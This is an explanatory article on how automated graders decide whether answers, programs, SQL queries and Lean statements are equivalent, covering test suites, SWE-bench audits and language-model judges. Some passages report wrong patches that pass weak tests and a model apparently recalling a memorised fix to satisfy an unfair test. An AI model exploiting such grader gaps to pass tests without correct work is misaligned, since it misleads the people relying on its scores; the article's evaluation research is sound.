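For Claude, 536 replies passed only against the passage and five passed only against the reference answers. Part of this gap arises because the comparison with the reference answers deducts points for meaningful omissions and additions but can't take the question into account. It might mark down "secondary school" for leaving out "teachers", even though the question made the missing word obvious.

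Sekharan and colleagues report that comparing meanings reverses the ranking, with an overall score of 92.8 for Claude and 91.7 for Gemini. The reversal depends on partial credit, because Claude had many more replies that scored between 0.80 and 0.94, which add to its total without passing. Counting only the replies that passed would add 315 correct answers for Claude and 247 for Gemini, leaving Gemini ahead by 89.1% to 88.4%.

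The passage test also accepted more than 90% of the replies to questions that SQuAD labels unanswerable. Some of those labels may be wrong, but GPT-6 Luna may also have made the same mistakes as the models it was grading, because SQuAD's writers designed these questions to look answerable. Sekharan and colleagues used no human markers to settle the disagreements, so the high acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the replies were correct.

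## The same behaviour: programs, database queries and formal statements

Two programs that do exactly the same job may share hardly any code, so it helps that a grader can run programs, unlike sentences. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 bug fixes that reviewers had judged correct. In 45 of them the code differed from the developers' own fix, so a text comparison would have rejected all 45.

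Two programs are behaviourally equivalent if they give the same output on every permitted input. Most programs have too many permitted inputs to test, so the grader has to reason about the code or test a sample.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, published by the logician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, applies to properties that depend only on what a program computes, such as returning 0 for every input, and not to properties of its text, such as having fewer than 20 lines. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. Computing the same function as a given reference program is such a property, so no automated grader can correctly decide whether every submitted program matches the reference.

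Even for a very simple reference program, no automated grader can always decide whether another program behaves the same way. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program P and input x, whether P stops when it runs on x. Suppose the reference program ignores its input and returns 0. For any P and x, we can write a program Q that runs P on x and then returns 0. If P stops, Q behaves exactly like the reference program. If P runs forever, Q never returns anything. A perfect grader could therefore decide whether P stops by comparing Q with the reference program, which would contradict Turing's result.

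The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but methods exist for some restricted classes. A function of two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a grader can try every one, but a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many. Programs that only add and multiply their inputs a fixed number of times compute polynomials, which a grader can expand and compare. Equivalence is also decidable for regular expressions, the patterns that many programs use to search text. Someone may still find a proof for a particular pair of programs outside these classes.

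For two programs that always stop, a search through the inputs will eventually find a difference if there is one, but will never end if the programs agree everywhere. This is the reverse of the symbolic zero test, which can prove two formulas equal but not unequal.

### What a test suite can show

A test suite is a list of inputs with the expected output for each. Here are two functions for the mean of a list:

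```python
def mean_a(xs):
    if len(xs) == 0:
        return 0
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)

def mean_b(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs)
```

Suppose the tests are [4], [1, 3] and [2, 2, 5]. Both functions return 4, 2 and 3, so both pass. On the empty list, `mean_a` returns 0 and `mean_b` crashes because it divides by zero. Adding more tests would reveal this difference only if one of them used an empty list.

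One failed test shows that two programs are not equivalent, provided that its expected output is right, but no number of passed tests proves that they are. Testing at random points works much better for polynomials because two different polynomials agree at few points. Different programs can agree on almost every input, as when a function is correct except when its input is 73,912.

`mean_b` is wrong only if the task allows empty lists. In that case, adding a test with an empty list would catch an error that a weak test suite misses. If the task rules out empty lists, the two functions are equivalent on every permitted input, and the same test would reject a correct program.

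A program has to pass every test, so adding a test to a suite can only turn acceptances into rejections. Short test suites therefore tend to produce false positives, and long ones can produce false negatives. By contrast, an extra check can only add acceptances in answer graders that accept a reply as soon as one check succeeds.

### EvalPlus and the missing tests

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 small Python tasks, had an average of 9.6 tests per task. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a tool called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764.1, about 80 times as many.

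EvalPlus showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each task and some existing tests, and asked for difficult inputs. This gave about 30 inputs per task. A program then made many more by changing these slightly, for instance by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. The reference solution supplied the expected outputs. For 83 of the tasks, Liu and colleagues specified which inputs were permitted, so the tool could discard the others.

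One task asks for the elements common to two lists, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't keep its elements in order. Small sets of small numbers often come out in order anyway. The program passed all the original tests but failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1].

When Liu and colleagues evaluated 26 models on the new tests, GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. Across the models, scores fell by up to 19.3% of their original value when a model had one sampled attempt at each task, and by up to 28.9% when it had 100. Some rankings also changed. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, scored lower than ChatGPT on the original tests (71.3% against 73.2%) but higher on the new ones (67.1% against 63.4%).

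The choice of tests mattered more than the number. GPT-4 still scored 86.0% on about 11 tests per task, chosen to run every branch of the code that the full suite ran. It scored 78.7% on about 14 tests per task, chosen because they had caught wrong programs from other models. That is most of the way down to its score on the full suite of 764. Running a line of code doesn't reveal a mistake in it unless the test also checks the right output.

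Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in the reference solutions themselves, affecting 11% of the tasks. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. EvalPlus takes its expected outputs from the reference solutions, so the team rewrote and retested every solution.

An enlarged test suite can also reject too much, so a lower score under it is not always more accurate. MBPP, another set of small Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and its extended version adds about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, collected 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests during a training run but failed the added ones. An audit confirmed only 48% of them as wrong.

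### Wrong patches that pass

SWE-bench tests models on larger programs. Each task comes from a real change to an open-source project. The model receives the project's code and an issue, usually a bug report, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The grader runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these failed before the developers' own fix and must now pass, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 tasks that human reviewers approved. The public set of SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder tasks.

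Developers write such tests to confirm their own fix, so the tests may not separate every correct fix from every wrong one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a test for the Python package seaborn that checks whether a curve-fitting function can handle missing data. The test deletes whole rows, so x and y are always missing together, and a patch that was still incorrect passed.

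In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 patches from three coding systems, all of which had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

They then had a language model look for tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and found such tests for 260 patches. One of these patches was for a bug in the algebra library SymPy. With automatic evaluation turned off, SymPy gave an error about imaginary coordinates even when a point's coordinates were real. The patch removed the error by skipping the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

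A difference from the developers' fix isn't always an error, though. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51, which often happens when an issue doesn't say what the program should do in an unusual case. Professional developers also disagree about whether patches are correct. In a study that Wu and colleagues cite, 35 developers rated 189 patches, with five ratings for each patch, and all five ratings agreed for only 118.

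In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write subtly wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then to write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, or about 20%. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

That 20% depends on the new tests being fair. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 where the new tests required some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before counting. Excluding those 53 tasks would still leave 1,683 rejections, or 15%. Some of the remaining tests are debatable. In one Django task, 25 patches failed because they didn't convert a database password to text before passing it on, but the paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords.

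The harness, the software that runs the tests and reads the results, can also be faulty. Wu and colleagues cite an audit in which repairing the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches in the Verified set, without any new tests. In an older benchmark for repairing the programming language PHP, the harness ran the tests partly with the patched version of PHP itself.

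### Working patches that fail

Tests can also enforce details that aren't in the issue. In the table below, the pylint and SymPy rows come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), and the Django rows come from Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

| Project | The issue asks for | The tests also require |
|---|---|---|
| pylint | type hints in class diagrams | a function with the name `get_annotation` |
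| SymPy | one missing root of an equation | fixes for two other issues |
| Django, date field | no crash when a form contains an enormous year | the exact return value "0-0-0" |
| Django, `add` filter | joining a string to a "lazy" string, which Django evaluates only when needed | adding two lazy integers |

OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests enforced one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the issue didn't request. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. Even if the other 362 tasks had no serious flaws, about 16% of the benchmark would be seriously flawed.

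A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorised the original fix. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. Overly specific tests can therefore give an advantage to models that saw the project's later code in training.

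OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public Pro tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249. Leading models were already scoring 80.3%, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks. They can do this because some broken tasks have tests that are too weak, and because a model can sometimes guess or remember a detail that the task leaves out.

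Aggarwal and Hu looked for overly specific tests without running any code. Two language models read the issue and the tests for each task, and the method flagged the task only if both judged that a reasonable correct fix could fail the tests. On tasks with known labels, it caught 89% of those that human auditors had found too specific and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best systems solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

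To check the flags, the researchers had a language model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they did the same for tasks that neither model had flagged, where 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the ones they inspected from this second group fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct.

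In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. When a test looked too specific, they counted it as faulty only if a language model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and the test rejected it. By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) reject at least one correct fix. The result still depends on models' judgements of whether each alternative was reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect requirements without seeing the models' verdicts, and for 33 of them both agreed that neither the issue nor the project's code settled the detail.

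Adding the missing requirement to the issue gave further support. On the repaired tasks, a small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

The same collection also makes the opposite error, passing patches that are wrong. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that passed on the tasks kept after the audit. They confirmed that 26.1% were wrong by running an example that each patch had broken, and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct.

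*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) defines the ideal as passing every solution that satisfies the instructions and failing all others. Its last round of audits flagged 200 of the 731 Pro tasks. Engineers repaired 68 of them, kept 43 unchanged and discarded 89. Such audits can find violations but can't certify that none remain, because the number of possible solutions is unlimited. Careless repairs can also introduce new errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which language models wrote tests to close gaps in existing suites, and 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected even the reference patch.

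### What counts as behaviour

"The same output on every permitted input" is exact only after someone has decided what counts as output. A function's return value does, but several other effects may matter too.

**Speed.** Two programs can return the same value at very different speeds. A function that computes a Fibonacci number by calling itself for the two numbers before it needs about 40 billion calls for the 50th number, while a loop that adds up from the start needs about 50 additions. If a grader sets a time limit, this difference becomes part of the behaviour. Liu and colleagues counted three slow reference solutions in HumanEval as defects.

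**Side effects.** A function can find the largest number in a list by scanning it, or by sorting the list and returning the last item. If it sorts the original list instead of a copy, it also reorders data that the rest of the program uses. A test that compares only the returned values won't detect this change.

**Order.** If a task asks for the distinct words in a text, a program may list them alphabetically or in order of appearance. A grader should compare the two lists as sets unless the task specifies an order. Human reviewers had approved one Verified task whose test required a fixed order for a list without duplicates, but Aggarwal and Hu's method flagged it. Nearly all the top systems passed anyway because they happened to choose that order.

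**Floating-point numbers.** Computers round most decimals, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two programs that add the same numbers in different orders can fail an exact comparison, so the grader needs a tolerance.

Some programs also behave differently from one run to the next, because they use random numbers or depend on timing. Wang and colleagues ran each test 20 times on both versions of the code and kept a test only if one version passed it every time and the other failed it at least once.

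### Database queries

A database query is a program whose input is a database. Most are written in SQL, a language for selecting and combining rows of tables. Benchmarks for models that translate questions into SQL usually run the model's query and a reference query on one database and compare the resulting tables. But two queries are equivalent only if their results match on every database with the same schema (the description of a database's tables and columns).

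The queries in each row below differ, but can easily return the same result on one particular database:

| Reference query | Model's query | Smallest table that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| customers over 30 | customers aged 30 or over | one row: a customer aged 30 |
| the cities where customers live, each listed once | the city of every customer | two rows: two customers in one city |
| cities with more than two customers | cities with more than three | three rows: three customers in one city |

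**Testing on many databases.** A grader can fill the tables with random data and compare the results again. Suppose each table has ten customers with random ages from 0 to 99. The first pair of queries agrees whenever nobody is exactly 30, which happens in about 90% of such tables. With 20 tables, the grader still accepts the wrong query about 13% of the time. It is much more likely to catch the error if it takes the number 30 from the query and puts customers aged 29, 30 and 31 in the table. As with other programs, passing the tests doesn't prove that the queries are equivalent.

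**Checking with a solver.** *SpotIt* (2025) describes a method that checks whether two queries give different results on any database with at most K rows per table, where K is a chosen limit. A program translates this question into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, which looks for values that make the formula true. Any values it finds define a database on which the queries differ. If it proves that there are none, the queries are equivalent on all databases within the limit. Without a limit, deciding whether two queries are equivalent is undecidable in general.

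Larger limits take longer to check. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) uses a solver called VeriEQL in a training reward, with a limit of two rows per table and 30 seconds per check. The solver runs only if the two queries have given the same result on the benchmark's own database, so it can only turn acceptances into rejections. Two rows are enough to show that the queries differ in the first two pairs in the table, but not in the third, where both queries return nothing when there are only two customers.

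VeriEQL also treats every column as either whole numbers or text, which can hide a difference. For whole numbers, "more than 9" and "at least 10" mean the same thing, but a price of 9.50 satisfies only the first. The solver may also return no verdict.

A solver can also reject a correct query because of a database that could never exist. If the schema allows negative ages, for example, the solver can reject a query for mishandling a customer aged −5. The reference query may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a sample of text-to-SQL questions in which 62% had annotation errors, which a stricter equivalence check can't correct.

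### Formal statements

Lean can check a proof with near certainty, but someone first has to translate the problem into Lean. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement matches the intended problem. A grader can assess a model's translation by comparing it with an expert's reference translation.

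Comparing the text of two formal statements is too strict. One translator may write that n is even, which Lean's mathematical library defines as n = r + r for some r, and another that 2 divides n. Lean has a built-in test, definitional equality, under which two expressions match if they become identical once Lean unfolds the definitions and carries out the computations. This is still too strict, because it treats the two versions of "even" as different and can do the same to statements that list the same assumptions in a different order.

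Alternatively, the grader can accept the model's statement if a prover can derive it from the reference statement and vice versa. This handles both versions of "even" and assumptions listed in any order.

Testing whether a prover can derive P and Q from each other also accepts far too many pairs. If Q is a theorem, a prover can prove it without using P, and that proof still counts as a derivation of Q from P. So "there are infinitely many primes" and "2 + 2 = 4" each follow from the other. Two false statements also imply each other, since anything follows from a falsehood. With a perfect prover, the test would only check whether P and Q have the same truth value.

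The test is useful only because provers are limited. If a prover can't prove a hard theorem from scratch but can derive it quickly from Q, then Q is probably close to the theorem. The test becomes weaker as provers improve. Suppose a model translates a hard theorem about whole numbers but accidentally assumes that n is both even and odd. No such n exists, so the translation is vacuously true. A weak prover can't derive the real theorem from it, so the grader rejects the translation. If the prover could prove the theorem unaided, the grader would accept the translation.

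BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) still requires each statement to be derived from the other, but restricts the proof steps. A language model proposes the two derivations using only a short list of permitted steps, such as rewriting a term or applying the other statement, and Lean checks them. The permitted steps should be strong enough to turn one wording into another, but too weak to prove the theorem without using the other statement.

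A short list of allowed steps misses equivalent statements that need a small lemma to connect them, while a longer list accepts more unrelated theorems as equivalent. The language model may also fail to find a derivation that exists. Easy theorems are a problem under any list, since simple computation proves a statement like 2 + 2 = 4 without using P. A grader can guard against this by trying to prove Q with the same steps but without P. If that works, deriving Q from P is not evidence that they match.

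Formal grading has a similar weak point. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates answers into formal statements before proving them. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong. They also cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 problems, 398 of them confirmed by machine-checked proof. Some statements were empty, which makes a model's score too high, and others were impossible to prove, which makes it too low.

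## Language models as judges of equivalence

Unit converters, zero tests and test suites each handle one kind of answer. A language model can read any kind, so many developers now use one as the grader and call it a judge. Nobody can write down the exact relation that such a judge computes, so its developers collect responses, have people label each one correct or wrong, and count how often the judge's verdict matches the label. Two answers then count as the same if the labellers would accept one in place of the other.

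### What the judge receives and returns

A judge normally receives the question, the reference answer and the model's response, and returns "correct" or "incorrect". The response may be the whole text, including the working, or only the extracted final answer.

Whether two answers count as equivalent can depend on the question. In an item from *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), Zoe has picked five apples, six remain on the tree, and the question asks for the difference. The reference answer is 1 and the reply is −1. The human label is "correct", presumably because −1 still gives the right distance between the numbers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss rejected the reply because the signs differ.

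Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *CompassVerifier* that if the reference lists several acceptable answers, giving one of them can be enough. A judge that sees only the reference and the reply can't tell whether the question asks for one answer or all of them, or whether it requires a simplified form.

The judge's prompt also helps define which answers count as equivalent. The judge prompt in *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) allows only trivial simplifications. In its examples, 1.5 matches 3/2, but 3245/5 does not match 649. Yan and colleagues tell their judge to accept any answer that it can transform into the reference answer, so 3245/5 should match 649. The two judges could therefore disagree with each other even if each agreed perfectly with its own annotators.

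### Prompted, trained and layered judges

A general model can judge equivalence from a prompt without further training, but its accuracy depends heavily on the setup. When Zheng and colleagues tried two prompts on gpt-oss-20b, switching from one to the other raised its accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench from 70.3% to 78.1% but lowered it on VerifyBench-Hard from 85.9% to 79.5%. Letting the model reason first can matter even more. Qwen3-8B scored 59.1% on VerifierBench when Liu and colleagues asked for an immediate verdict, and 85.6% when Zheng and colleagues let it reason, although the prompts also differed.

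xVerify is a family of models trained only to judge answers, the smallest with half a billion parameters. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, collected 191,600 responses from 19 models and used about a quarter of them. GPT-4o labelled each response twice, with different prompts. People labelled all the test examples, but in the training data they checked only the harder mathematics and the responses on which GPT-4o's two labels differed. The team then added variety by rewriting answers as equivalent expressions, renumbering multiple-choice options and rephrasing closing sentences.

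Chen and colleagues report accuracy above 95% for every version on their own test sets. Other teams measured lower accuracy for the 8-billion-parameter version: 92% on VerifyBench, 83% on VerifyBench-Hard and 75% on SCI-VerifyBench. Its main advantage is that it uses less compute than a reasoning judge, because it returns a single token while a reasoning judge may write hundreds or thousands.

To train CompassVerifier, Liu and colleagues had experts read 5,000 labelled examples and record why judges had failed. They grouped the reasons into more than 20 types and used these as templates for new training examples. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, and an algebra program checked them. Together these additions raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 87.5%. The largest version reached 90.8%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1,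 but GPT-4.1 and the other general models had to answer without reasoning.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), whose benchmark is also called *VerifyBench*, found that general models tend to accept more answers than trained judges do. In one test, judges read the full response but could write only eight tokens, and 45% of the responses were correct. The trained judge xVerify-9B accepted 85% of the correct answers and had an accuracy of 91%, while the general model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 94% and had an accuracy of 84%. These figures imply that xVerify-9B accepted about 4% of the wrong answers and Qwen2.5-7B about 25%. When judges could write up to 4,000 tokens, the general model Qwen3-14B was slightly more accurate than xVerify-9B (91.1% against 90.9%) and accepted more of the correct answers (94% against 89%).

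A layered grader applies rules first and sends a language model only the answers that the rules reject. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) starts with a SymPy-based check, then uses the judge to determine whether "a competent mathematician would accept the prediction" as having the same mathematical content. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) uses a similar arrangement with Llama-3-70B as the judge. TinyV, a small model built to provide rewards during training, is also used this way.

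Using the judge only on answers that the rules reject saves computation and limits how many verdicts depend on the judge. But the judge can then only add acceptances, and most of the answers it receives are wrong. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rules accept 540 of these and no wrong ones. The judge gets the other 60 correct answers and all 400 wrong ones. If it judges 95% of each group correctly, it accepts 57 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Recall rises from 90% to 99.5%, but about a quarter of the judge's acceptances are false positives.

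A hand check should therefore sample the cases that reach the judge. *Beyond Scalars* does this and reports over 95% agreement on 100 verdicts. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

Li and colleagues instead recommend running a lenient general model first, then having a strict trained judge review the answers it accepts. The second step can only remove acceptances, so this order suits a developer who is more worried about false positives than false negatives.

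Yosef, Anschel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* that symbolic comparison can't handle the variety of mathematical notation and answer formats, and they propose a language model judge instead. According to gentic.news, their framework fixes failures in Lighteval and SimpleRL, two codebases for testing and training models. The usual example, 1/2 against 0.5, is weak evidence for replacing symbolic tools, because Math-Verify already matches the two. The case is stronger for answers that a parser can't read, but a layered grader would send those to a judge anyway.

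### Building the benchmarks

Five sets of labelled responses test how well judges work:

| Benchmark | Responses | How the team selected them | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifyBench (Yan and colleagues) | 2,000 | one correct and one wrong per question | 50% |
| VerifyBench-Hard (Yan and colleagues) | 1,000 | five models split three to two | 29% |
| VerifyBench (Li and colleagues) | 3,989 | one per expert-level question | 45% |
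| SCI-VerifyBench (Zheng and colleagues) | 2,500 | five models disagreed | about 50% |
| VerifierBench (Liu and colleagues) | 2,817 | models or prompts disagreed | just under 40% |

Yan and colleagues took questions from 41 sources and collected answers from 22 models. Llama-3.3-70B gave each answer a provisional label, at least two people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The final set has equal numbers of numerical, algebraic, multiple-choice and short-text answers. The annotators could see Llama's labels while they worked, which may have influenced their own.

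For VerifyBench-Hard, the annotators worked without provisional labels. Five models judged about 1.45 million responses, and the team took its examples from those on which the models split three to two. In one example, the task was to sort 19 words alphabetically. The response put its words in the right order but left out "cortex" and "foot", and the annotators labeled it wrong.

The questions in the other VerifyBench come from university courses and academic competitions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered all of them. Two people labelled each response and a third reviewed the labels. Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.88 to 0.92. Annotators marked a response wrong if its final answer was wrong, even if the working had reached the right result. Since every response came from one model, the benchmark doesn't test how judges handle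 other models' styles.

For SCI-VerifyBench, experts labelled the responses on which the models disagreed most. Zheng and colleagues kept only test examples on which the experts agreed with each other, and favoured those where the experts disagreed with the models.

VerifierBench began with 1.3 million responses. Three Qwen2.5 models judged them without reasoning, and Liu and colleagues discarded those on which all three agreed. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses with consistent verdicts went into the training data, and people labelled the others. They used a third label, "invalid", for responses that were cut off, repetitive or refusals, and for questions that were themselves flawed. General models were much worse at recognising invalid cases than at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

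### Results on four benchmarks

*AutoVerifier*, published in August 2026, compares graders on four of these sets, using the VerifyBench of Yan and colleagues:

| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.6% | 70.8% | 46.7% | 61.5% | 57.4% |
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% | 60.3% | 59.9% | 65.8% |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
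| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 90.8% | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, ordinary prompt | 96.3% | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.8% | 92.4% | 89.9% | 93.1% | 93.1% |

Math-Verify scores only 66.95% on VerifyBench, largely because half of the answers are multiple-choice or short text. It scores 55.0% on multiple-choice answers and 51.6% on short text, both close to guessing, but 85.6% on numbers and 75.6% on algebraic expressions.

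Small differences between rows mean little, because some of the figures come from other teams' runs. The table lists CompassVerifier-32B at 86.2% on SCI-VerifyBench, but Zheng and colleagues measured 78.0%. CoSineVerifier, the judge with a unit converter, averaged 92.73% on the three benchmarks for which it has results, and AutoVerifier averaged 93.03% on the same three. The last two rows are easier to compare, since both use GPT-5.4-Mini.

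### Why benchmark accuracy isn't the everyday error rate

A useless grader's score depends on the share of correct answers in the benchmark. A program that rejected every answer would score 50% on VerifyBench and 71% on VerifyBench-Hard. GPT-4o scored 93.2% on VerifyBench but 72.6% on VerifyBench-Hard, barely better than that program would.

Selecting disputed cases also lowers the scores, and it mostly explains the low average on VerifyBench-Hard. On every example, at least two of the five models used for selection gave the wrong verdict, so their average accuracy on those verdicts can't exceed 60%. The same models averaged 60.6% when Yan and colleagues tested them on the finished benchmark, compared with 91% on VerifyBench.

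Most responses in ordinary use are easier to grade than those in hard benchmarks. If 2% of a model's answers are as difficult as the benchmark's and the judge gets 10% of these wrong, they add only 0.2 percentage points to its overall error rate. The rest of its errors come from easier cases, which the hard benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's researchers, for example, found very few errors when they checked the SimpleQA grader. To measure the judge's error rate for a particular model and dataset, a developer has to label a random sample of the model's responses.

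### How AutoVerifier turns errors into rules

AutoVerifier combines a library of rules with a language model. To build the library, its developers repeated the following steps for ten rounds, using GPT-5.5 to draft the rules:

1. Run the current grader on 5,000 labelled examples and collect the verdicts that differ from the labels.
2. Group these errors by the kind of answer and the kind of mistake. Drop any group that rests on a single example or is specific to one benchmark.
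3. Write a "rule card" for each remaining group. The card states when the rule applies, how it compares the answers and when it must abstain. It also lists examples the rule should handle and similar-looking ones that could mislead it.
4. Turn the card into code if the comparison is mechanical. Otherwise, add its advice to the language model's prompt.
5. Test the new code on the card's examples, then replay all 5,000. Reject it if it introduces a wrong verdict or merely duplicates an existing rule.

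The developers then froze the rules and their order. The grader uses the first "correct" or "incorrect" verdict that a rule returns. If no rule returns either, GPT-5.4-Mini grades the answer. Unlike the layered graders above, AutoVerifier can therefore reject an answer without calling the model.

One rule came from a question about corn genetics. The reference answer was AaCCRr and the reply was AaCCrr, which describes a different plant. Converting both to lower case makes them identical. The rule therefore keeps the capitals, extracts the complete identifier from each answer and rejects the reply if the identifiers differ. If the reference identifier appears anywhere in the reply, the rule abstains, because the reply may be correct but worded in an unexpected way. The same rule distinguishes the alloys ZCuPb30 and ZPbSn10Cu5.

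On the four benchmarks, the rules decided 2,665 of 8,295 cases and never contradicted a label. They corrected 149 errors that GPT-5.4-Mini made with the same prompt. Rewriting the prompt raised the average by 0.26 points, and adding the code raised it by another 1.76.

The replay step catches errors that the other checks miss. Of the 200 draft rules the developers reviewed, the full set of checks accepted 20, with no errors on replay. Without the full replay, the other checks would have accepted 51, introducing 17 wrong verdicts. A small set of obvious rules, such as exact matching of final answers, slightly lowered overall accuracy.

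Replay can only show that a rule agrees with the labels. If annotators repeatedly made the same mistake, or followed a convention that another developer would reject, the method would turn that mistake or convention into code. A developer can at least read the rule and delete it, which is much harder to do with a pattern that a trained model has learned.

### Cases on which people differ

Some human labels are wrong. One VerifyBench question asks for the possible eccentricities of a hyperbola, and the answer is e ≥ (1 + √5)/2. A response gave e ≥ √((3 + √5)/2), which is equivalent because squaring (1 + √5)/2 gives (3 + √5)/2. The judge worked this out and accepted the response, but the human label is "wrong", and Yan and colleagues present the case as an error by the judge.

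In other cases, the right grade is unclear. In one puzzle, three lions are yellow and the question asks for the colour of a fourth, Lily. The reference answer is "yellow". One response said Lily might be yellow but that the text doesn't say so. The annotators marked it correct, while gpt-oss rejected it because the response never settled on a colour. In a similar puzzle, the annotators marked a response wrong for saying it couldn't determine the colour.

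*AutoVerifier* reports a hand check of 80 of the grader's remaining disagreements with the labels, 20 from each benchmark. The developers attributed 53 to the label or an ambiguity and 27 to the grader. They were assessing their own system, so an outside review might give a different split. They also checked only disagreements, so they would have missed any wrong label that the grader matched.

Benchmark developers often leave out unclear cases. Liu and colleagues excluded numerical answers with no clear limit on acceptable error, and Zheng and colleagues excluded examples on which their experts disagreed. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but they give little information about how a judge treats the excluded cases in practice. AutoVerifier argues that many apparent ambiguities follow unstated conventions, such as when a rounded value is acceptable, and that a grader can learn these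 from examples. This works if the grader's developer wants the same conventions as the annotators. Otherwise, the developer has to state the convention in the question or the prompt.

### Comparing answers or solving the problem

A judge that reads the question may start to solve it. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes a case where the task is to find the largest value of xy(72 − 3x − 4y) for positive x and y with 3x + 4y < 72. The proposed answer, 1152, is correct, with the maximum at x = 8 and y = 6. The judge tried to find the maximum itself, made a mistake and gave the wrong verdict.

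Many developers forbid this. Yan and colleagues tell the judge to rely only on the reference answer. The prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also tells the judge to treat the reference as authoritative and to use the question only to interpret it. There is good evidence for relying on the reference, because when Yan and colleagues removed it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and all but the smallest of the 12 models lost at least five percentage points.

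A judge that only compares responses with a reference answer will enforce the reference even when it is wrong. One VerifyBench-Hard item asks for the second derivative of f(x) = cos x − sin x at π/6. The second derivative is sin x − cos x, so the value is (1 − √3)/2. One response gave this answer, but the benchmark labels it wrong, so a judge that solved the problem correctly and accepted the response would be marked as mistaken. Defenders of comparison can reply that a judge's own solution is usually less reliable than a checked reference, and that developers can look for wrong references separately. A judge could also flag a suspect reference for human review without changing its verdict.

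Comparing answers can still take real mathematics. In the hyperbola example, the judge had to prove that two expressions with square roots were equal, although the proof required no knowledge of hyperbolas.

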